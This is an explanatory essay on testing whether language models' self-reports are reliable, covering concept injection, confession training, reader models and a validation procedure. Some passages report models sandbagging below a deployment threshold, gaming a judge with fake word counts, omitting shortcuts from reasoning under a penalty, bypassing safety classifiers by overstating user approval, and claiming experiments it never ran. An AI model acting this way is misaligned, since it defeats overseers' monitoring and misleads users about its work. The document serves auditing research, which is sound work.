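Before training, the model reported 3 of 240 injections and raised 4 false alarms in 60 trials without an injection. After training, it detected 95% of injections of 20 concepts it had not trained on. At the weakest strength, it also named 17 of the 20 concepts correctly (85%). Its success rate across all four strengths was lower, at 70%, because stronger injections often made it keep repeating "I detect". It raised no false alarms in 60 trials.

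The record on false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the 60 trials with nothing injected could differ only in the wording of the question and in chance. The true rate could still be as high as 6%. The study never tested a random vector or an odd prompt, such as the instruction to be obsessed with something, which fooled other models, so a "yes" might mean only that something was unusual. The model's ability to name the injected concepts is better evidence. It identified "tornado", "octopus" and "cactus" at every strength without having been trained on their vectors, so it must have learned something general about reading directions. Its mistakes included reporting "origami" as a thought about "lie", which was one of the training concepts.

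Fonseca Rivera also argues that the model meets Lindsey's internality criterion, since it reports a detection before it names the concept. But the model was trained to produce a sentence in that order, so the order is weak evidence of internality. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim to show metacognitive representation, and acknowledges that the model may simply translate a disturbance into the most likely noun.

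Training did produce a report that depends on an internal state, at least for an artificial state. It may not have built the whole path from the state to the report, since a bias vector that Macar and colleagues trained had a similar effect on another model just by making it use information it already had.

### Training on the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took their labels from interpretability experiments. They trained models to answer three kinds of question:

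- What sort of text activates a given direction in the residual stream?
- If a researcher replaces an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of", does the model's answer change, and to what?
- If a multiple-choice question comes with a hint, would removing the hint change the answer?

For the last two, they compared how well Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B could learn to predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of predictions that were exactly right:

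| Model answering about Qwen3-8B | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Before training, Qwen predicted that the hint mattered in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had arranged for it to matter in about half. Training can therefore change the silence about hints seen in the planted-hint studies, at least when someone asks about a particular hint.

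The most practical result is that Llama-3.1-8B, the model under study for the first kind of question, learned to describe its own directions from less data than Qwen needed to describe them. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama had already reached 71% of its final score for matching reference descriptions. Qwen had reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's. At that point Qwen was doing worse than a crude method that copies the description of the most similar direction in the training data.

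This is probably because Llama can already use vectors of this kind, while Qwen must first learn to translate them. But a model doesn't have to be describing itself to have this advantage. Llama-3-8B, a slightly older model with very similar activations, described Llama-3.1-8B's directions as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0 against 76.2 out of 100). Song, Mahowald and Hu had found a similar result for grammar when they compared nearly identical models.

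The experiment also deliberately has no live connection between the model being explained and the model explaining it. Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, which they acknowledge is not strictly self-explanation. In the hint task, the copy receives only text, so if someone altered the original to ignore hints, the copy would keep predicting the old behaviour. Training one network to describe itself has a different problem, because the training can change the network and make its own labels out of date. Geiping had to solve this problem in the work on routing.

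The labels don't have to be perfect. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that a judge model had scored at zero, and attributed only about 27% to unexplained errors by the trained model and a larger share to poor reference labels. One direction was labelled as responding to technical terms in computing, but it actually responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. Random mistakes in the labels tend to cancel out, because the truth is the easiest pattern to learn. Mistakes that consistently favour a flattering account would be much more harmful.

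In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li (2026) defines the aim of this research as a model that is introspective, meaning that its explanations agree with its mechanisms and behaviour, that changing either changes the other, and that it explains itself better than a different model could with the same resources. The second condition is close to what Smith and Maes required of programs. Suppose users' suggestions sway a medical model's diagnoses. If developers train the model to stop following these suggestions, its account of how it reaches a diagnosis should change. If they instead train it only to say that it ignores suggestions, it should start ignoring them. Li accepts that nobody may be able to enforce this condition for every kind of change.

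### Rewarding a confession

Users mostly want to know less technical things, such as whether the model cut corners. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to answer that question separately. After the model has replied to a user, a system message asks it for a confession covering the instructions the reply should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the reply, so a model that cheated can keep any reward it gained by cheating and get more for admitting it.

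In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all replies, including those in which it behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20% of replies, for example, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its misbehaviour.

The judge model has no answer key, so it isn't obvious why training should produce honest confessions. OpenAI tested whether it does, using a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their actual length, and this increasingly fooled the judge. The same judge scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

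In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the effort involved. Admitting that the word counts are wrong is much easier than writing a good letter to that specification, and a judge who knows where to look can confirm the admission.

That argument weakens as the misbehaviour gets subtler. Let $q$ be the chance that the judge notices a trick the confession leaves out, and $e$ the chance that it misunderstands an honest explanation and marks it down. If the penalties are equal, admitting the trick pays only when

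$$q > e$$

For a false word count, $q$ may be well above $e$. But if the judge would catch a trick once in a thousand times and misunderstand it once in twenty, the model does better by confessing to some minor fault instead. Training then rewards the model for predicting what the judge will believe. A heavier penalty for omissions would help, but only if the judge notices some of them.

According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. Rewarding candour can't make a model report what it has no access to. Barak and colleagues found a different failure in a later training run. Confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), where the model learned that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of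 the failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues call these cases borderline, but an auditor would probably care more about the reason than the wrong answers, and the reason is harder to check.

The confessing model can use cached activations from its original reply as well as the text, and Barak and colleagues think this might give it extra insight. They had not yet tested whether it confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's. If it does equally well on both, it is judging the transcripts as a careful outside reader would. The results so far are good evidence that training can make a model more candid about its conduct, but not that it has better access to its states.

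A fixed form also limits what a model reports, since the model may answer every question honestly and never mention something nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues expect the chain of thought to be better at revealing such surprises. In their tests, a monitor trying to detect the influence of things like hints often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases.

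OpenAI's method trains the same weights that produce the ordinary replies. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest persona in a separate LoRA adapter, which is switched off during normal work, so training it can't change the ordinary replies. The paper also describes research in which training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions led them to admit hidden objectives too, so candour may generalise beyond the examples used to teach it.

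### Asking a different model

Developers can instead leave the model unchanged and train a second model to read its activations. Belinda Li calls this approach *extrospective*. A researcher records activations from the first model, passes them to the second and asks it in ordinary language what they contain. Qwen's descriptions of Llama's directions are a simple example.

The main advantage is that the reader writes the answer instead of the model under study. If that model has learned to deny a goal, its denial doesn't carry over into the reader's answer, and rewarding the reader for accuracy can't teach the model under study to give pleasing accounts of itself. Researchers can also check the reader directly by planting known content in the activations it reads, or by asking it the same question about different activations.

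But a reader model usually needs more training data and receives only the activations somebody has selected for it. Because it is also a language model, it can confabulate about another model by producing a plausible guess. It may also identify the factors in a decision but not how they are related. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, activation-reading tools did not improve predictions of what had caused a behaviour, which suggests that this is a real limit.

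Neither approach can confirm a report that nobody can check independently. A judge can check a confession that points to a faked test in the code, and researchers can check a reader's account of a concept they injected. For a motive or a lasting goal, a developer has to hope that accuracy on the checkable cases carries over. Belinda Li worries that users would lose trust if a chatbot and a separate reader gave conflicting accounts. But such a conflict is useful to an auditor, because it shows that at least one of the accounts is wrong. Li and colleagues recommend always checking a model's self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

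### A penalty that taught silence

Google's accidental penalty is an example of training that made a model's account of itself worse. The penalty was for taking shortcuts to a high score without properly doing the task, but it also reached the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for a small training run that was not part of any production model:

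| Change over the training run | |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for such terms would have thought that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, when they had probably become more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled, from 11 to about 46.

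In a comparable run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the omissions. The model could avoid that penalty more easily by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning than by no longer using it.

Confession training tries to avoid this by rewarding admissions and keeping that reward separate from the reward for the reply. The two rewards have to stay separate in practice, however. If developers used confessions to decide which replies to penalise, a model could again do better by keeping quiet.

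### Change the state and ask again

Self-reports could score better after training because the model has learned a better description of its internal state, or because its reports are better connected to that state. To find out which, a researcher can stop training the reports, change the state without giving the model any new description of it, and ask the same question again.

Suppose developers train a model with the chocolate habit to report that it has the habit. They could then remove the habit by training the model on ordinary recipes that contain no statements about itself. If the model still says it adds chocolate, it had learned only to repeat that statement. If it stops saying so, its report probably depends on the habit, or on something that changed along with it. Binder and colleagues ran a test like this on self-prediction, and Geiping ran one on routing. In both tests, the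 models' reports mostly changed to match what the models now did.

If further training is meant to change a model's internal state but the model's report doesn't change to match, the result is harder to interpret. Belinda Li credits Sam Marks with the objection that the training might damage the mechanism behind the reports instead of changing what it reports. Researchers should therefore check that the model still reports its other states correctly, or change the state by editing activations instead of weights.

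The same method could be used to test confessions of sandbagging. A researcher could prepare two runs in which the model gives the same wrong answers, in one because it is trying to stay below the threshold and in the other because an edit to its activations has made it forget the relevant facts. Since the text is identical, whether the confession differs between the runs should show whether it depends on the model's reasons or only on the transcript. The edit might itself push the model towards words such as "mistake" or "deliberate", so the researcher would also need to check for this by applying the edit when asking about somebody else's wrong answers.

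## When can a self-report be relied on?

Changing a model's internal state and asking it again is an important test of a self-report, but it doesn't catch every error. Researchers can combine this test with the other checks from earlier experiments into one procedure. They have to run the procedure separately for each kind of report, because a model that can name an injected word may have no access to its goals.

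### Six steps for one kind of report

1. *Name the state and measure it without asking the model.* The description has to be precise enough for a measurement to prove the report wrong. This catches false reports, and also reports too vague to be false.
2. *Change the state and keep the text the same.* This catches true descriptions that don't depend on the state, such as the essay marker's answers based on the note about the writer.
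3. *Give the text to an outsider.* A similar model reads the same transcript and answers the same question about the first model. This catches answers that anyone could work out from the conversation. Such answers may be right, but they fail the standard that Song and colleagues set for introspection.
4. *Change something else.* Researchers alter a different state, add a random vector of the same size, or put something odd in the prompt, as Singh and colleagues did. This catches a report that would respond to almost any disturbance.
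5. *Repeat the test on states that arise naturally.* This catches an ability that works only for strong, artificial states.
6. *Look for a motive to misreport.* Training, the prompt or the look of a test may favour one answer whatever the state is. Varying these catches a model that has access to the state but isn't candid about it.

Martorell and Bianchi carried out much of this procedure for mood ratings. To check their measurements, they told each model to reply in a particular mood, such as the happiest way possible, then deleted the instruction and measured the activations over the reply. The scores differed significantly in the right direction for 31 of 32 combinations of model and mood. For the fourth step, they steered two small Llama models along 20 random directions as a control. Steering along a mood's own direction had a larger effect than all the random directions in only four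 of eight cases. Without the control, the other four might have looked like evidence that the ratings followed a particular mood.

A passing result also applies only to the wording the researchers used. When Zou and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B which of ten positions had received an injection, it raised no false alarms if the positions were labelled A to J in order. But when the labels were the words "one" to "ten" in shuffled order, it named a position in half of the trials without an injection.

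### "I am not pursuing any aim other than your request"

A coding agent might fix a bug and then report that it had no other aim. No experiment can test for every other aim at once, so a researcher has to pick one, such as steering customers towards a particular cloud provider.

The first four steps are possible today if the researcher plants the aim. They can train it into a LoRA adapter and count how often the agent recommends the provider with the adapter on and off. Then they run both versions over the same transcript, which never mentions cloud providers, and ask each whether it has any other aims. If both say no, the denial is not evidence either way about the planted aim. If only the version with the adapter reports an aim, the researcher still has to change the behaviour in another way to rule out causal bypassing.

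Researchers can use the version without the adapter as the outsider and ask it about the agent in the transcript. To check specificity, they can swap in an adapter for another aim, or for a harmless habit such as writing formally. If the agent says it favours the cloud provider under all three adapters, it is not reporting its aim.

Researchers mostly can't carry out the fifth step, because nobody has a reliable way to measure an aim that arose in ordinary training. Developers do sometimes catch suspicious actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model got around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal. Researchers could use such cases to test self-reports, but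 they would first have to decide whether bypassing a check to finish a task counts as another aim.

The same card describes how the agent could make a candid statement that is wrong. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, to look for differences between a model's internal states and what it wrote. In some transcripts, the model took a consequential action that the user hadn't asked for, while the tool's descriptions indicated that the model represented the user as having approved the action. If asked about its aims, such a model could accurately report what it represented and still mislead the user. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic chose ones that its monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common the problem is.

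Researchers can do part of the sixth step by varying who seems to be asking, whether the situation looks like a test, and what the operator's instructions demand. The instructions matter because, when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it goes along with prompts to assert claims it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do. Training history is harder to vary. When Anthropic interviewed versions of the model from partway through training, one answered that it would hedge criticism of the company because "the audience is also the trainer".

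A model may suspect that it is being graded even when nothing in the text shows it. In one simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model, nobody mentioned graders, but the tool's descriptions repeatedly presented the conversation as a graded exercise. The model behaved well there, but such a suspicion could have influenced both its behavior and any answer about its aims.

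### What a denial is worth

A causally connected report can still be weak evidence if the model misses most of what it is supposed to detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, Opus 4.1 detected about 20% of injected concepts at the best setting and raised no false alarms in 100 trials. Its true false-alarm rate could still be above zero. A model with a false-alarm rate of $p$ has a $(1-p)^{100}$ chance of raising none in 100 trials. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so 3% is a cautious estimate.

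Now suppose there is a 10% chance that some state is present, and the model answers a question about it at these rates. After a "yes", the probability is

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.03} \approx 43\%$$

and after a "no" it is

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.97} \approx 8.4\%$$

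A "yes" makes the state about four times as likely, while a "no" hardly changes the probability. Eliminating false alarms would make a "yes" conclusive but would only lower the probability after a "no" to 8.2%. A "no" would be stronger evidence if the model detected the state more often. The model would have to detect it 54% of the time for a "no" to halve the probability to 5%, and 91% of the time to reduce it to 1%.

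Asking a model again whether it is in a given state adds little evidence. Ten independent denials would lower the probability that it is in that state to 1.6%, but ten denials from the same network aren't independent, because a network that has no access to the state the first time probably won't have any the tenth time.

These rates only illustrate the calculation. They come from tests in which a researcher injected single words at the most favourable layer and strength, using a prompt that explained what to look for. Nobody has measured the corresponding rates for aims that arose in training. If a model with a hidden aim is just as likely to deny it as a model without one, a denial is no evidence that the aim is absent.

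### Some reports need less support than others

| Report | What people can check it against | What they need before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | The right answers | A good record on similar questions |
| Current topic of thought | Injected concepts and tools that read activations | The first four steps, then tests on natural states |
| Method used | Logs of actions, or experiments on the network | A log, or an experiment on that type of problem |
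| Lasting goals | Planted goals, and behaviour in many settings | All six steps, including success with goals nobody planted |

Statements of confidence are the easiest self-reports to check. If a model gives a confidence of 80% on a thousand questions, about 800 of its answers should be right. A user who only wants to know how far to trust an answer doesn't need the figure to depend on the network's own uncertainty, because a good estimate of how hard such questions usually are would also work. The difference matters when a question looks easy but the network is unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A good record on one kind of question is also weak evidence of reliability on another kind, or in the next version of the model.

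A model's reports of what it is currently thinking about are harder to rely on, because the model may detect a planted thought but misidentify it. They are still easier to test than the other reports in the table, because a researcher who plants the thought knows the correct answer.

Reports of method vary in how easily they can be checked. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no tools for running code, so a list of its tools was enough to refute the claim. The autoencoder's descriptions at those words also indicated that the model was making up the experiment. But no log records how a network adds two numbers internally, or how a model composed the poem about elephants that Comșa and Shanahan asked for.

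Goals come last because every difficulty applies to them at once, including a motive to hide the answer.

### How developers use self-reports

The idea of validating self-reports before relying on them predates the injection experiments. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) called language models' self-reports at the time spurious for many reasons. They proposed training models on questions about themselves that have known answers, while limiting training that would bias the replies. They hoped this would produce something like introspection that would carry over to questions about experiences and desires, whose answers nobody knows. To check whether this worked, they suggested testing whether reports were consistent across contexts and between similar models, whether models were confident in them and maintained them under pressure,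 and whether interpretability evidence supported them.

Anthropic's welfare assessments now use several of these checks. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, another Claude model conducted about 25 interviews on each of 41 questions. Mythos 5.1 rated its feelings about its circumstances at 4.41 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7 where 4 is neutral. Its positions scored 7.53 out of 10 for consistency across interviews. Its ratings were only 0.69 points higher when interviewers led it toward positive answers than when they led it toward negative ones. It also made the same main points as Opus 5.

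A merely descriptive self-model would also do well on these checks. A learned description doesn't change between interviews, and two models trained on the same description will agree. Anthropic finds the agreement between its models unsurprising, partly because stable documents such as its constitution may shape the views it asks about. Interpretability could offer stronger support, but Martorell and Bianchi point out that the few studies comparing self-reports with an internal measure, including one by Anthropic, took that measurement after asking the question, which may already have changed the internal state.

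The models' warnings about their own reports are reasonable, but they accompany nearly every response, so they can't help a reader tell the good reports from the bad. In 93.9% of responses, Mythos 5.1 said that it might be answering positively only because of its training, and in 89.8% it said that its reports were unreliable because it lacked strong introspective abilities. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 called its reports unreliable 97% of the time. Anthropic suspects that Mythos 5.1 picked up the worry about training from discussions in its training text, and doesn't attribute it to advanced self-awareness. Three instances of Mythos 5.1 read a draft of Anthropic's assessment, and all three objected to that passage.

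In these assessments, Anthropic combines self-reports with other evidence, such as the emotions a model expresses during training and the tasks it chooses. The company acknowledges that it can't yet separate the effects of welfare from those of character, tone and awareness of being tested. Some outside evaluators use much the same material. *Eleos AI Research*, an online summary, reports that the organisation based its independent welfare assessment of Claude Mythos Preview mainly on what the model said in interviews. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz found few surprises in Anthropic's most recent welfare assessment, from November.

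Anthropic gives self-reports a much smaller role when it assesses danger. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. None of the eight is that the models deny having hidden aims. Claude's own review of the assessment appears in a separate section towards the end, and readers can treat its criticisms as points to check.

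The search for hidden motives in Mythos 5.1 likewise did not rely on the model's written reasoning. A Claude-based investigator compared transcripts with the autoencoder's descriptions, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In one pattern, the model gave introspective answers while internally treating them as a scripted performance. This complicates assessments based on interviews, but it doesn't prove those answers false, since people can rehearse true statements.

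### Leads or false confidence

Imperfect reports can still save investigators a lot of work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs contain the state an investigator is looking for. At the rates used above, the model answers "yes" in 47 runs, and 20 of those answers are correct. Inspecting 47 runs at random would turn up about five with the state. Asking the model takes almost no effort, and a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check.

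A self-report can give engineers a useful lead even if it is wrong about the model's inner life. Anthropic found that about 1% of the distress Mythos 5.1 expressed in post-training came from broken or impossible tasks. Engineers can check whether a task is broken and fix it without first knowing whether the model feels anything.

The danger is in the other 953 runs, which all come with a denial even though 80 contain the state. A team may inspect the 47, find 20 problems and believe it has found nearly all of them. Averages such as 4.41 out of 7 can also create false confidence, because they look like measurements of a state but may only measure a habit of answering. And where nobody can check a lead, as with most goals, people can start to treat it as evidence because they have nothing else.

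Checking a report with another language model does not fully remove this danger, because both models may make the same plausible guess.

A model's admission is worth treating as a lead, but relying on its denial can create false confidence. Investigators can therefore decide in advance which runs they would inspect if they had no self-reports. They can add a run to that list because of an admission, but they shouldn't remove one because of a denial unless somebody has measured how often the model detects and reports that kind of state.
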